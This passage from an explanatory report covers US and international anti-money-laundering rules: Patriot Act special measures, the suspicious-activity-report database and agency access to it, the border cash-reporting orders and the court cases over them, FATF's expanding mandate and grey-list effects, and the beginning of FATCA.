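Foreign banks make most dollar payments through correspondent accounts, which are accounts they hold at American banks. Section 311 lets the Treasury restrict those accounts. The Treasury must first consult the Secretary of State and the Attorney General and find reasonable grounds to conclude that a foreign country, a foreign bank, or a type of account or transaction is "of primary money laundering concern". It can then order American banks to take one or more of five "special measures", which the U.S. Congress' *USA PATRIOT Act* (2023), the current text of the law, sets out:

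1. keep records of the transactions involved, or report them
2. find out who really owns certain accounts that foreigners hold in the United States
3. identify the foreign bank's own customers who pay directly through its American account
4. identify the customers whose transactions it routes through a correspondent account
5. close such accounts, refuse to open them or accept them only on conditions

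The Treasury can impose any of the first four measures by order, but the order lapses after 120 days unless a regulation replaces it. The fifth always requires a regulation, so the public can comment before it becomes final. But the proposal alone can cause a bank to fail. In February 2018 FinCEN proposed to cut off ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks. Depositors withdrew their money, and the European Central Bank declared ABLV failing within two weeks. FinCEN has more recently proposed the same measure against the Swiss bank MBaer, citing Venezuelan corruption and illicit Russian and Iranian business, according to a notice that RegAlert reproduces. The 2024 proposal on cloud customers copied the idea of special measures.

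### Section 352 and the owners behind companies

Banks had needed written AML procedures since the 1980s. Section 352 of the USA PATRIOT Act extended that duty to every type of business the Bank Secrecy Act defines as a "financial institution". WilmerHale told clients at the time that the PATRIOT Act would reach "a whole new set" of businesses, including insurers and investment companies. Each business needs internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing, which Covington's *FinCEN Proposes Reform of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) calls the traditional pillars. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed revised requirements that would keep all four and add an explicit duty to assess risks.

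The Treasury used only part of this power. Officials were not ready to regulate every trade Congress had listed, so in 2002 they exempted travel agencies, car dealers and several others, first for six months and then indefinitely.

In 2016 FinCEN issued its customer due diligence rule, which added what its *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) calls a "fifth pillar". Under section 326 a bank had to identify the company that opened an account, but not generally the people behind it. Cleary Gottlieb's *FinCEN Issues Exceptive Relief to Streamline Beneficial Ownership Requirements* explains that the new rule, which took effect on May 11, 2018, was meant to fill that gap. A bank must identify everyone who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person who controls it. It must also understand the purpose of the account and monitor it, two requirements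 that brought back much of the 1998 proposal.

FinCEN did this by regulation, using its existing powers. It issued the final rule about a month after the Panama Papers, a huge leak from a law firm that set up offshore companies, but had been working on the rule since 2012. A separate effort to make companies report their owners to a government registry needed a new statute.

The rule is still in force, but FinCEN eased it with a relief order in February 2026. A bank must now identify a company's owners only when the company opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on the earlier answers, or when the bank's own risk procedures require it. The November 17 proposal would make this change permanent. It would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number for a company's owner. The Internal Revenue Service issues these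 numbers to taxpayers who cannot get a Social Security number, many of them immigrants.

FDIC chairman Travis Hill welcomed the November proposal, saying it would give banks more flexibility to concentrate on the greatest threats (FDIC, 2026). WilmerHale advised banks to be careful with the proposal's immigration provisions, because Congress, state authorities or a later administration might ask why a bank collected such information and whether it did so to help immigration enforcement.

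### Strip clubs in Las Vegas

In October 2003 the FBI was investigating whether Michael Galardi, who owned strip clubs in Las Vegas, had bribed local politicians. On October 28, agents faxed subpoenas to two stockbrokers for the financial records of Galardi, his lobbyist, several current and former officials, and at least one politician's spouse. *PATRIOT ACT*, by Kalil and Tetreault, cites sources who said the agents had used section 314 to look for hidden proceeds of bribery.

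A Justice Department spokesman, Mark Corallo, knew of no earlier public corruption case in which agents had used the Act. Senator Harry Reid of Nevada said Congress had meant it for "activities related to terrorism and not to naked women". Laura Murphy of the ACLU told The Washington Times (2003) that Attorney General John Ashcroft had presented the Act to Congress as a way to prevent another terrorist attack.

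Corallo replied that members of both parties on the Judiciary Committee had discussed using some provisions in "regular criminal investigations". The Act's text allows this. Section 314 covers people reasonably suspected of terrorism or money laundering, which can include hiding a bribe. The Act's findings mention drug trafficking and financial fraud as well as terrorism. Within six weeks of the Act's passage, the Congressional Research Service had described its reach as "broader" than its main targets. But Corallo conceded that many members had probably been interested only in the anti-terrorism measures.

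The Las Vegas search was mission creep when judged by the reasons Ashcroft gave, but under the statute's wording it was an expansion that Congress had chosen. Congress had acted so hastily that some members, including Reid, did not recognize the expansion two years later.

It is uncertain how much section 314 added to the investigation. Section 314 produces leads, but the brokers received subpoenas, which prosecutors could have obtained long before 2001. Smith acknowledged in a November 2003 column, *Corruption probe meets parameters of act's foes*, that the techniques might turn out to have been "on the books for decades". The corruption was real, and a jury convicted two of the former county commissioners in 2006. But agents also obtained the records of two city councilmen, Michael Mack and Michael McDonald, whose names did not appear in the court papers when prosecutors announced the charges,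 according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Commission chairwoman, former officials indicted*.

### What expired and what did not

Only 16 of the surveillance powers in Title II of the Act had an expiry date, although Kalil and Tetreault wrote that the Act itself would expire in 2005 unless Congress renewed it, and in 2001 Reed Smith had given bankers a similar date. Congress made 14 of the 16 powers permanent in 2006 and set new expiry dates for the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and secret court orders for business records. Both lapsed in March 2020.

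The AML provisions in Title III had no expiry date. Section 303 instead let Congress end the whole title, from October 1, 2004, by passing a one-sentence joint resolution. The powers would therefore continue if Congress did nothing, whereas an expiry date would have required their supporters to win another vote. Congress never passed the resolution, and it repealed section 303 on December 17, 2004, eleven weeks after that option took effect.

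## How did suspicious activity reports become a general investigative database?

The identity details a bank collects under the Patriot Act normally stay at the bank until an investigator asks for them, but a suspicious activity report (SAR) goes straight to FinCEN, where thousands of officials can search it without asking the bank or a judge. Congress made this possible in 1992 with a law broad enough to cover suspicions of almost any crime. Officials then gathered the reports in one place and later let large agencies copy them in bulk.

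### One form, sent to one place

Before 1996, banks reported suspected crimes on criminal referral forms and sent copies to several agencies. The Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act of 1992 let the Treasury require a report on any suspicious transaction relevant to "a possible violation of law or regulation", a category much wider than money laundering. FinCEN (2026) traces the Treasury's power to set minimum standards for AML programs to the same act. In April 1996, officials replaced the referral forms with a single suspicious activity report (SAR), which banks sent only to FinCEN. This reduced banks' paperwork and let investigators search reports from every bank at once.

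The $5,000 threshold for SARs drops to $2,000 for money-transfer and check-cashing shops, as GAO notes. Bank regulators' own rules also require banks to report any suspected crime by bank staff, whatever the amount. The $5,000 figure has stood since 1996, and inflation has roughly halved its real value.

The 1992 act forbade banks to tell anyone involved in a transaction about the report, and the ban now covers officials too. In 2021 a judge sentenced Natalie Mayflower Edwards, a former FinCEN adviser, to six months in prison for passing SARs to a journalist. Secrecy keeps suspects from moving their money, but it also prevents Dana from correcting errors in a report about her.

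Courts disagree about how far a bank's protection from lawsuits goes. In *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that a bank is protected only if it had a good-faith suspicion. The appeals court in New York found no such requirement in *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999). Under either ruling, filing a report is usually safer for a bank than not filing.

### Seventeen times as many reports

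FinCEN counted about 81,000 SARs filed by banks in 1997, the first full year of the new form. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2009) reports that banks filed about 163,000 in 2000 and 649,000 in 2007. The regulators, investigators and bankers whom GAO interviewed attributed the increase mainly to monitoring software, which flags far more activity than staff can, and to well-publicized penalties that led other banks to look harder for suspicious activity. During the same years, the Treasury extended the duty to file SARs to money services businesses, casinos and securities brokers.

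Totals for all types of business, with currency transaction reports (CTRs) beside them, show how differently the two have grown:

| Year | SARs | CTRs |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | about 280,000 | 12.9 million |
| 2022 | 4.3 million | 20.6 million |
| 2023 | 4.6 million | 20.9 million |
| 2024 | 4.7 million | 20.5 million |
| 2025 | 4.8 million | 21.5 million |

From 2002 to 2025, SAR filings grew about seventeenfold, while CTR filings rose by two-thirds. Unlike CTRs, which are triggered by a fixed sum of cash, SARs depend on what a business finds suspicious, so filings can grow even if customers' behavior doesn't change. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025), the ten institutions that filed the most SARs that year sent about 45% of the total.

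Some of the behavior that leads to a report is ordinary. FinCEN analyzed reports that might relate to human smuggling, covering nearly $5 billion in suspected activity. Money services businesses had filed about 97% of them, and 59% of those businesses' reports listed the lack of a verifiable family connection between sender and recipient as a reason for filing. A migrant's relative might make such a transfer to pay a smuggler through a stranger's account, but so might someone helping a friend with the rent.

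### Who can search, and what they leave behind

An agency first signs an agreement with FinCEN that sets the terms for searching the reports directly. Its authorized staff can then search the whole collection without the case-by-case review that section 314(a) requests get.

In June 2023, 165 federal and 162 state and local law enforcement agencies had such agreements. Regulators and national security agencies can also have them, and the total grew by 32 agencies between fiscal 2024 and 2025. More than 12,000 people had access in 2024. American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*, on GAO's 2020 findings, reports that more than 85% of federal agencies had direct access, compared with 54% of state agencies and 1% of local ones. Agencies without direct access must go through FinCEN or a state coordinator.

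By FinCEN's count, federal agencies ran 96% of fiscal 2025's searches through their own systems rather than FinCEN's search tool. As of March 2023, nine of them had agreements to download the data in bulk and combine it with their own files. The nine included the FBI, the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In June 2026, the Treasury asked banks for reports on possible undocumented workers. Because of this bulk access, immigration agencies can get those reports without subpoenaing a bank.

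FinCEN has less control over those copies than over its own system. It does not track how agencies use the data they download, though its agreements require them to keep access logs. The Treasury's inspector general found in 2023 that FinCEN had not made sure all these agencies deleted records that FinCEN had withdrawn as inaccurate, duplicate or sensitive. Since June 2024, FinCEN's portal has shown users only CTRs from the current year and the previous ten. But officials told GAO that the FBI, CBP and ICE kept their copies indefinitely, although ICE was working on a time limit.

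Even FinCEN's own system keeps an incomplete record of who has seen what. It logs when a user opens, downloads or exports a report, but not when the user reads details from a CTR on the results page. An official could look up Dana's deposit there without leaving a record of having seen it. GAO also cites a 2024 audit in which the inspector general faulted FinCEN's controls over outside agencies' user accounts.

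In two 2024 staff reports, the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee objected that officials can search Americans' financial records without a warrant, and alleged that some searches targeted people for their politics. These are one party's reports, but the point about warrants is correct, since *United States v. Miller* still governs bank records.

Congress chose to allow much of this broad use. It gave the Bank Secrecy Act a broad purpose clause from the start, and it has told FinCEN to run a data service for the whole government. The bulk downloads are closer to reuse that Congress never voted on, because FinCEN and the agencies arranged them by agreement.

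### How many reports anyone reads

Businesses filed more than 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had accessed about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal by the end of that period. For 2023 only, GAO also counted access through the agencies' internal systems, and found that they had accessed less than 3% of the ten years' reports that year. These figures only roughly measure how many reports were read, because a user can download 5,000 reports in one session without looking at any of them, and viewing the summaries on the results page isn't counted.

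A low share does not prove that the reports are useless. Officials at one agency told GAO that even a search with no matches can tell them something. Stronger evidence against collecting so many reports is that the agencies have substitutes. In GAO's survey, an estimated 90% could have used SARs about matters other than structuring in place of CTRs, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently.

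SARs seem to get more attention than CTRs. IRS criminal investigators ran 2.2 million searches against SARs in fiscal 2025 and 1 million against CTRs, according to the agency's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*. Agencies used FinCEN's portal to access SARs about structuring more than 450,000 times each year from 2019 to 2022, though some of those were repeat visits to the same report.

GAO estimates that 47% of agencies with direct access search currency transaction reports (CTRs) as standard practice in every investigation or prosecution, and most investigators search all types of report at once. They most often find CTRs relevant to fraud, money laundering, drugs and organized crime. From 2020 to 2022, IRS investigators opened only about 35 cases a year based on a CTR.

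The FBI has published the share of its open investigations that it can link to SARs or CTRs. In fiscal 2025, the share was 47.6% for its organized-crime drug program, 38.8% for complex financial crime and 15.1% for international terrorism. These figures show how often people under investigation appear in the reports, not whether the reports helped.

Users say the reports help. In FinCEN's 2025 survey, 91% of respondents who searched the data called it valuable for detecting and deterring crime. But only about 1,400 people answered, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness. In *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), GAO had already judged FinCEN's user surveys unreliable.

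Better evidence is scarce because agencies rarely connect a report to the result of a case. GAO found in 2022 that agencies mostly did not track how they used the reports or what effect that had, so FinCEN could tell banks little about which ones had been useful. Officials at four agencies told GAO that they do not mention currency transaction reports in court records or warrants, so a defendant may never learn that one contributed to the case.

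### The two-hundred-dollar reports

FinCEN can also collect more reports by lowering the cash threshold in particular places. In 1988 Congress let the Treasury do this by order, because launderers were keeping their transactions below $10,000. *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explains how officials first expected these geographic targeting orders to work. The Treasury would pick an area, perhaps only a few city blocks, and send a confidential order by certified or registered mail to each business it chose. A 1991 order went to a single money-transfer firm after an informant found evidence of wrongdoing there.

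In March 2025, FinCEN published a far wider order. It required every money services business in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report all cash transactions above $200. More than a million people lived in the area. FinCEN said it was pursuing drug cartels.

Esperanza Gomez Escobar owns Novedades y Servicios, a small San Diego shop that cashes paychecks and sends money transfers. She had never filed a CTR, because the shop had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000. The order covered at least 99% of the shop's business. She estimated that the forms would take 14 to 17 extra hours a day, and the shop usually has one person on duty. In the one week the order applied to her, she lost at least half of the customers she explained it to. Some feared the government would put them on a list of criminals. A competitor five minutes' drive away did not have to file the reports.

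She sued, and a trial judge blocked the order for all covered businesses in the San Diego area. In July 2026 the appeals court upheld the block by two votes to one. Judge Lucy Koh's reasoning was as follows:

1. The 1988 law lets FinCEN act only by "order", which in administrative law means a decision about particular parties.
2. This order applied to every business of one type in the area, named none of them and rested on general facts about the border.
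3. It was therefore probably a rule, and FinCEN should have invited public comment before issuing it.
4. FinCEN had also probably acted arbitrarily, because it had not considered what compliance would cost.

The government could offer only a draft memo on costs, dated "March XX", and its lawyer could not say what the date meant. Judge Kenneth Lee dissented because he thought the shop had not yet shown irreparable harm.

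Texas businesses brought their own cases. A trade group sued in San Antonio, where the judge in *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses v. Bondi* called the choice of ZIP codes arbitrary and criticized the government for not considering how cartels would respond. Two more businesses sued in El Paso in May 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*. Both Texas courts blocked the government's order, but only for the businesses that had sued.

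On December 7, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, also upheld a block. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod wrote that FinCEN seemed to have "plucked the number out of thin air", according to Raw Story's *Deep-red court torches Trump's cartel crackdown over number 'plucked from thin air'* (2026). FinCEN's internal memo listed only two cases of cartels laundering money through such shops, and neither was on the border.

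By then the original order had long expired. FinCEN had replaced it three times:

| Order issued | Cash threshold | Area |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $200 | 30 ZIP codes in Texas and California |
| September 2025 | $1,000 | Added parts of Arizona and more of Texas |
| March 2026 | $1,000 | Added more of Arizona and parts of New Mexico |
| September 2026 | $1,000 | Parts of Texas and New Mexico only |

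In *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026), Gomez's lawyers at the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, welcomed the order's smaller area but complained that FinCEN was still collecting reports wherever an appeals court had not yet ruled. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, has since ruled, so New Mexico is the only part of the area still without an appeals court ruling.

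The lawsuits limited FinCEN, but mainly on procedural grounds. The law firm McDermott expects the reasoning to apply to other kinds of business, and advised its clients in *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* (2026) to keep records of their costs for future challenges. But the Ninth Circuit declined to decide whether the order violated the Fourth Amendment. FinCEN could still propose a $200 threshold as an ordinary regulation, though the public reaction to the 1998 "Know Your Customer" rules suggests that might be hard.

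Courts can also strike down reporting rules that FinCEN adopts through the proper procedure. FinCEN had used targeting orders to collect reports on some all-cash home sales before it replaced them with a nationwide regulation in December 2025. A federal judge in Texas struck down the regulation in March 2026. *Texas Judge Tosses FinCEN Rule On All-Cash Home Sales* (Beck, 2026) reports that the judge found FinCEN had failed to show why such sales should broadly arouse suspicion. *Texas Court Axes FinCEN's Anti-Money Laundering Rule* (Best Law Firms) reports that the ruling applied nationwide and that FinCEN suspended the reporting requirement. The ruling is stronger evidence of a limit on FinCEN's power to collect reports than the border cases are, because the judge objected to FinCEN's reasons for wanting them.

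FinCEN has kept using targeting orders elsewhere. In Law360's *Data Collection Push Signals New Era For Bank Compliance*, lawyers at Faegre Drinker said that a targeting order in Minnesota and President Trump's May order on bank data might be part of a wider shift.

### Proposals for fewer reports

While FinCEN was demanding more reports at the border, it was telling banks elsewhere that they could do less. In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators issued guidance saying that a cash transaction near $10,000 does not require a SAR unless the bank has some reason to suspect that the customer is avoiding the reporting rules. Dana's three deposits of $9,500 would therefore not require a SAR on their own, though her bank might still find the pattern suspicious. The guidance also said that banks do not have to record why they decided against filing, or separately review a customer after every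 SAR to see whether the activity has continued. The guidance did not change the law, but it removed some work that banks had been doing mainly to satisfy examiners.

FinCEN proposed a larger change on April 10, 2026, in a rule that would let businesses move staff and money from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. Once a bank had properly set up its AML program, its regulator could bring certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. According to FinCEN's summary, regulators would also have to consult FinCEN before taking some of those actions. Banks that worried less about examiners might file fewer needless reports. Comments closed on June 9, and FinCEN does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

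The proposal concerns the programs that businesses must run, so it would leave most of the reporting system alone:

- Businesses would still have to file SARs and CTRs, at the same dollar thresholds.
- Banks still could not tell customers about a SAR.
- Agencies would keep their access to the reports, including the bulk downloads.
- Programs would keep their four traditional pillars.
- A separate rule that will require investment advisers to file SARs would still take effect in January 2028.

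The proposal also leaves room for the programs' purpose to expand. Its definition of illicit finance, taken from a 2017 sanctions law, covers terrorism, drug trafficking, weapons proliferation, money laundering and other forms "as defined by the President". A president could arguably use that phrase to give the programs a new purpose without another vote in Congress.

Raising the cash threshold would shrink the collection much more directly. GAO calculated that a $20,000 threshold would have cut the number of CTRs by 65% in fiscal 2023. It recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports, and FinCEN agreed. The threshold review that Congress ordered in its 2020 AML law was due by January 2022, but FinCEN had not finished it as of May 2024.

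## How did an international standard-setter move from drug money to terrorism, weapons and tax?

FinCEN's rules apply only to businesses under American law, but most other countries now base their rules on AML standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris that publicly lists countries that fall short. In 1989 its founders asked it to focus mainly on drug money and to report in about nine months. It has since added terrorism, weapons proliferation, tax crime and cryptocurrency, and in 2019 its members removed the end date from its mandate.

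### One report, due in April 1990

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, created FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989. According to a legal note on the *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)*, the founding text is one very short paragraph of the summit's economic declaration. The task force was to assess existing cooperation against money laundering, consider further steps and report by April 1990. The paragraph referred to laundering in general, but it appeared in the declaration's section on drugs. FATF's anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), also gives drug trafficking as the reason for creating the task force, and cites a United Nations estimate that the trade brought in $300 billion in 1987.

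The task force's 16 members agreed on Forty Recommendations in 1990. They asked countries to make laundering drug money a crime, but only to consider covering the proceeds of other offenses. Bank supervisors had already gone further in their Basle Principles of 1988, which covered all criminal proceeds and which banks could adopt without waiting for a new law, according to the Commonwealth.

FATF followed in June 1996 with a revised text, *The Forty Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force on Money Laundering* (1996). It told every country to extend the money-laundering offense beyond drug money to serious crimes, though each could choose which ones. It also told countries to require reports of suspicious transactions, which the 1990 text had allowed them to leave voluntary. FATF attributed the revision to six years of experience and to changes in how criminals laundered money,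 and no scandal or attack prompted it.

The 1996 text asked countries only to consider the "feasibility and utility" of reporting all cash transactions above a fixed amount, which American law had required of banks since the 1970s.

### Eight recommendations in two days

After the September 11 attacks, the G7 finance ministers met in Washington on October 6, 2001, and welcomed FATF's decision to hold a special session on terrorist financing. The G7 had requested the session, according to International Information Programs (2001), a publishing office of the US State Department. In *Remarks by Paul H. O'Neill United States Secretary of the Treasury*, O'Neill praised the FATF delegates for persuading other nations to adopt AML laws "without the force of law or treaty", and asked them to use that experience against terrorists.

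The session lasted two days and ended on October 30, four days after President Bush signed the Patriot Act. Delegates adopted eight Special Recommendations, published in *FATF Cracks Down on Terrorist Financing* (2001). Under these, countries were to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, require reports of suspected terrorist money and license informal money-transfer networks. Banks were to send the payer's name, address and account number with each transfer. The last recommendation concerned charities and other non-profit organizations. Members promised to comply with all eight by June 2002.

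FATF's next expansion, to new professions, began before the attacks. In October 1999, ministers of the G7 countries and Russia agreed in Moscow to consider giving AML duties to lawyers, accountants, auditors and people who set up companies. FATF included such duties in its revised Recommendations of June 2003, which also covered casinos, estate agents and dealers in precious metals and stones.

Lawyers resisted most fiercely, according to *Legal Professionals as Dirty Money Gatekeepers* (Tilahun, 2020). They argued that clients could not trust a lawyer who might secretly report them to the state. Bar associations asked FATF for evidence that launderers were exploiting lawyers. They also asked for guidance separate from the casinos', which FATF agreed to. Legal challenges had little success in Belgium, France and Britain, but in 2015 Canada's Supreme Court ruled for the lawyers on constitutional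 grounds.

Tilahun thinks the bar associations were also protecting their profession's public image and its right to govern itself. He may be right, but their motives don't weaken the constitutional argument. The Canadian ruling is good evidence that FATF's expansion has limits, because FATF cannot override a national court.

### Weapons, tax and the end of the end date

FATF added the financing of weapons of mass destruction to its standards in February 2012 and, in its own history, gives Iran and North Korea as the reason. Countries had to impose targeted financial sanctions "when these are called for by the UN Security Council" (FATF, 2012). This limited the addition, because the Security Council, rather than FATF, decides whom to sanction.

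The same revision made tax crimes a "predicate offense", meaning a crime whose proceeds count as dirty money. Tax was a new purpose for FATF, though not for American law. The governments of the G20, the main forum of large economies, had been pursuing tax havens since the 2008 financial crisis. The US Treasury welcomed the change, saying in *Statement by Under Secretary David Cohen on New Financial Action Task Force Recommendations* that it would help governments recover "lost tax revenue". Campaigners against tax evasion also welcomed it in a statement published by Global Witness (2012), but complained of remaining loopholes.

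FATF consulted the public before the 2012 revision. The first round drew 75 written responses, by FATF's count: 51 from the financial sector, 18 from other businesses and professions, and six from everyone else, including non-governmental organizations. Customers had very little representation compared with the businesses that would carry out the checks.

FATF turned next to cryptocurrency. It studied the risks in 2014, extended its standards to "virtual assets" in October 2018 and adopted detailed rules in June 2019, including a "travel rule" that requires crypto businesses to pass on customers' details with a transfer. Marshall Billingslea, the American official who was FATF's president at the time, listed the "sweeping new standards" on virtual assets among the advances made during the US presidency of FATF.

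Another item on his list was a mandate with no expiry date. FATF had worked under five fixed terms since 1989, and in 2016 it began a review meant to strengthen its institutional basis, according to its report to the G20. The review also covered its governance and legal status (FATF, 2019). On April 12, 2019, ministers meeting in Washington made the mandate open-ended. FATF (2019) explained that the threats it addresses are "enduring concerns" and need lasting political commitment. By then its staff had grown from three people to 50, and its membership from 16 to 38. The expiry dates had done little to restrain FATF, because its own members decided whether to renew the mandate.

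FATF defends this growth by arguing that criminals adapt to each safeguard, so the standards have to adapt too. This is a good argument for extending the standards to cryptocurrency, a new way of moving the same dirty money. It works less well for tax crimes and weapons, because adding them gave the standards new purposes rather than countering new laundering methods. Governments may have had other good reasons to pursue both through banks.

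In April 2026, FATF ministers agreed to focus on the growing threat of fraud (Lokmat Times, *FATF Ministers reiterate commitment to tackle illicit finance through coordinated action*, 2026). Fraud was already among the serious crimes FATF covers, so the agreement changes FATF's priorities more than the scope of its work.

### How FATF gets countries to comply

The Recommendations are not binding under international law, but in a history of their first 20 years, FATF acknowledged that they put "increasing pressure" on all countries when combined with its other procedures. The main procedure is the mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries visit, examine the laws and judge how well they work. FATF started monitoring its members in 1991. A fifth round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years, according to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American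 Development Bank working paper by Lagarda and Verastegui (2026). This round gives more weight to results than earlier ones did.

FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. The grey list is for countries that have agreed to fix their problems under FATF's supervision, and the black list is for those that are not cooperating. In February 2021 the grey list had 19 countries and the black list had only Iran and North Korea. FATF asks other countries to take countermeasures against blacklisted ones. It asks for no restrictions on grey-listed countries, but banks often impose their own.

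Suppose Dana buys spices from an exporter in a grey-listed country. Her payment probably reaches the exporter's bank through that bank's correspondent account at a larger foreign bank. In 1996, FATF already told banks to give "special attention" to business with countries that did not apply its rules, and national regulators passed such warnings on. In 2003, for example, Luxembourg's financial regulator issued a circular reminding firms to be particularly vigilant about clients and transactions involving countries on FATF's updated list (CSSF 2003). The larger bank may therefore have to ask more questions about each payment, and its regulator may penalize it for missing something. If the account earns little, closing it is cheaper than keeping it. Closing or refusing whole classes of accounts because the checks cost more than the accounts earn is called de-risking.

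Governments usually try to stay off the lists by passing laws. In 2015, FATF reviewed the terrorist-financing laws of nearly 200 jurisdictions, and 96 of them then passed new legislation to fix the faults it had found. These laws are hard to classify as either chosen expansion or unvoted reuse, because many of the parliaments did vote, but on standards that others had written and with a possible listing if they refused. Voters who disliked a measure had no direct way to remove the standard behind it, though they could vote out their own government.

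### What a listing costs

In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated how much grey-listing reduces capital flows, using quarterly data for 2000 to 2017, mostly on emerging and developing economies. Missing data reduced the main sample to 81 countries, 28 of which had been on the grey list.

A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because a country that lands on the list may have other troubles that scare investors away. There were 2,842 possible control variables, far too many for an ordinary regression. The authors used a machine-learning method called double-selection lasso, which works in three steps:

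1. Select the variables that best predict capital inflows, leaving grey-listing out.
2. Select the variables that best predict grey-listing.
3. Estimate the effect of grey-listing on inflows, controlling for every variable selected in either step.

The second step matters because something that strongly predicts a listing could bias the result even if it predicts inflows only weakly.

Grey-listing was associated with a fall in capital inflows of 7.6% of GDP (95% confidence interval roughly 4.6% to 10.5%). Inflows and GDP are both measured quarterly, so the fall is a much smaller share of a year's output. It is still a severe shock, since only about a quarter of emerging and developing countries had a larger quarterly decline during the global financial crisis.

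The size of the estimate depends on how many quarters around the announcement count as the listing:

| Quarters counted on each side of the announcement | Estimated fall in inflows, % of quarterly GDP |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 5.8 |
| 3 (main estimate) | 7.6 |
| 4 | 8.2 |

A wide window includes investors who leave early or late, but also more unrelated events. Listings were also rare, at about 0.7% of the observations. Resampling the data to compensate gave similar results, but it cannot supply more real listings. The study also found signs that some of the missing money had moved to informal channels, though not enough to explain the whole decline.

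Earlier studies of grey-listing had mostly found small effects or none. Kida and Paetzold summarize one exception, which used records from the SWIFT payment-messaging network and found that grey-listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments from abroad. Outgoing payments showed no consistent change.

Lagarda and Verastegui estimated that publication of the FATF listing alone reduced inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, after allowing for banks and investors that had already reacted to the evaluation. The fall was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. When a country came off the list, it regained only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows, perhaps because banks are slow to reopen relationships they have closed.

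The two papers report effects of different sizes, probably in part because they measured different things. Both support the view that the grey list hurts the countries on it, which is enough to explain why governments take it seriously. Neither paper measures whether listing reduces crime.

### The sentence about charities

The eighth of the 2001 recommendations said that non-profit organizations were "particularly vulnerable" to terrorist financing. It warned that terrorists could pose as a charity, use a real one as a conduit, or secretly divert its donations. Al-Qaeda had raised money through Islamic charities, so the concern had some basis. But the published text gave no cases or figures to show that non-profits in general were at special risk, and the claim covered food banks and sports clubs as well as aid groups in war zones. FATF kept the "particularly vulnerable" sentence in 2012,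 when it merged the special recommendations into the main list and this one became Recommendation 8.

The wording helped governments that wanted more control over civic groups. They could present new registration, audit or foreign-funding rules as an international obligation, and some also arrested activists or froze groups' accounts. In December 2020, Turkey's parliament passed a law whose title concerned the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The law also increased inspections of associations and let the interior minister suspend staff being prosecuted for terrorism offenses. The government said it was responding to FATF's recent evaluation, which had found real gaps in Turkey's controls. FATF still put Turkey on its grey list in October 2021, and later urged it to supervise non-profits according to their actual risk. FATF removed Turkey from the list in June 2024.

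Non-profit groups organized internationally and lobbied FATF to change the recommendation. In June 2016, FATF dropped the claim that the whole sector was particularly vulnerable. It instead called on countries to identify the organizations at risk and apply "focused and proportionate measures" to them.

Complaints continued, and in 2021 FATF studied the unintended consequences of its standards. It identified four problems: de-risking, people losing access to financial services, undue targeting of non-profits, and damage to human rights, especially to fair legal procedure. FATF argued that governments had often misapplied the standards. It had told them to match their measures to the risk, but many had regulated all charities alike.

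The defense is partly fair. After 2016, nothing in Recommendation 8 required a government to treat a sports club like a terrorist front. But from 2001 to 2016 the recommendation had described the whole nonprofit sector as suspect, so governments that applied broad restrictions in those years were following its wording fairly closely. FATF had also given them a reason to overreact, since a listing could harm a country far more than a few unfair audits would.

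FATF revised Recommendation 8 again in late 2023. The text now says that measures must not unduly disrupt or discourage legitimate non-profit work. FATF also issued new guidance with examples of what governments should avoid.

These revisions show that FATF can correct a bad rule without a court order, but that it does so slowly. Delegates adopted the original sentence at a two-day meeting, and removing it took 15 years. The correction needed an organized group of victims with the time and expertise to lobby in Paris, which ordinary bank customers do not have. The correction also narrowed only one rule. FATF has kept every purpose it has added since 1989, and its revisions do not repeal national laws passed under the old wording.

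The fifth round of evaluations will be a better guide to Recommendation 8's effect than its wording. Until now, countries have mainly feared being grey-listed for doing too little. If evaluators also mark governments down for burdening harmless charities, the recommendation will start to restrain the governments that once used it as an excuse.

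## How did the United States make foreign banks report on their customers?

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in March 2010, requires banks and other financial institutions outside the United States to identify their American customers and report them to the IRS. The United States can't directly enforce this law against a foreign bank with no American branch, so Congress tied compliance to the bank's income from American investments. If the bank doesn't report, anyone who pays it American interest or dividends must withhold 30% of the payment.

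Congress was already angry about secret Swiss accounts in 1970, but it put duties on American banks and the account holders, and people hiding money had little reason to report themselves. In February 2009, the Swiss bank UBS admitted helping American customers hide accounts from the IRS and agreed to pay $780 million. Congress passed FATCA a year later to help pay for a jobs law.

### What a foreign bank must do

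Under the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code*, a foreign institution escapes the 30% tax by signing an agreement with the IRS. It promises to:

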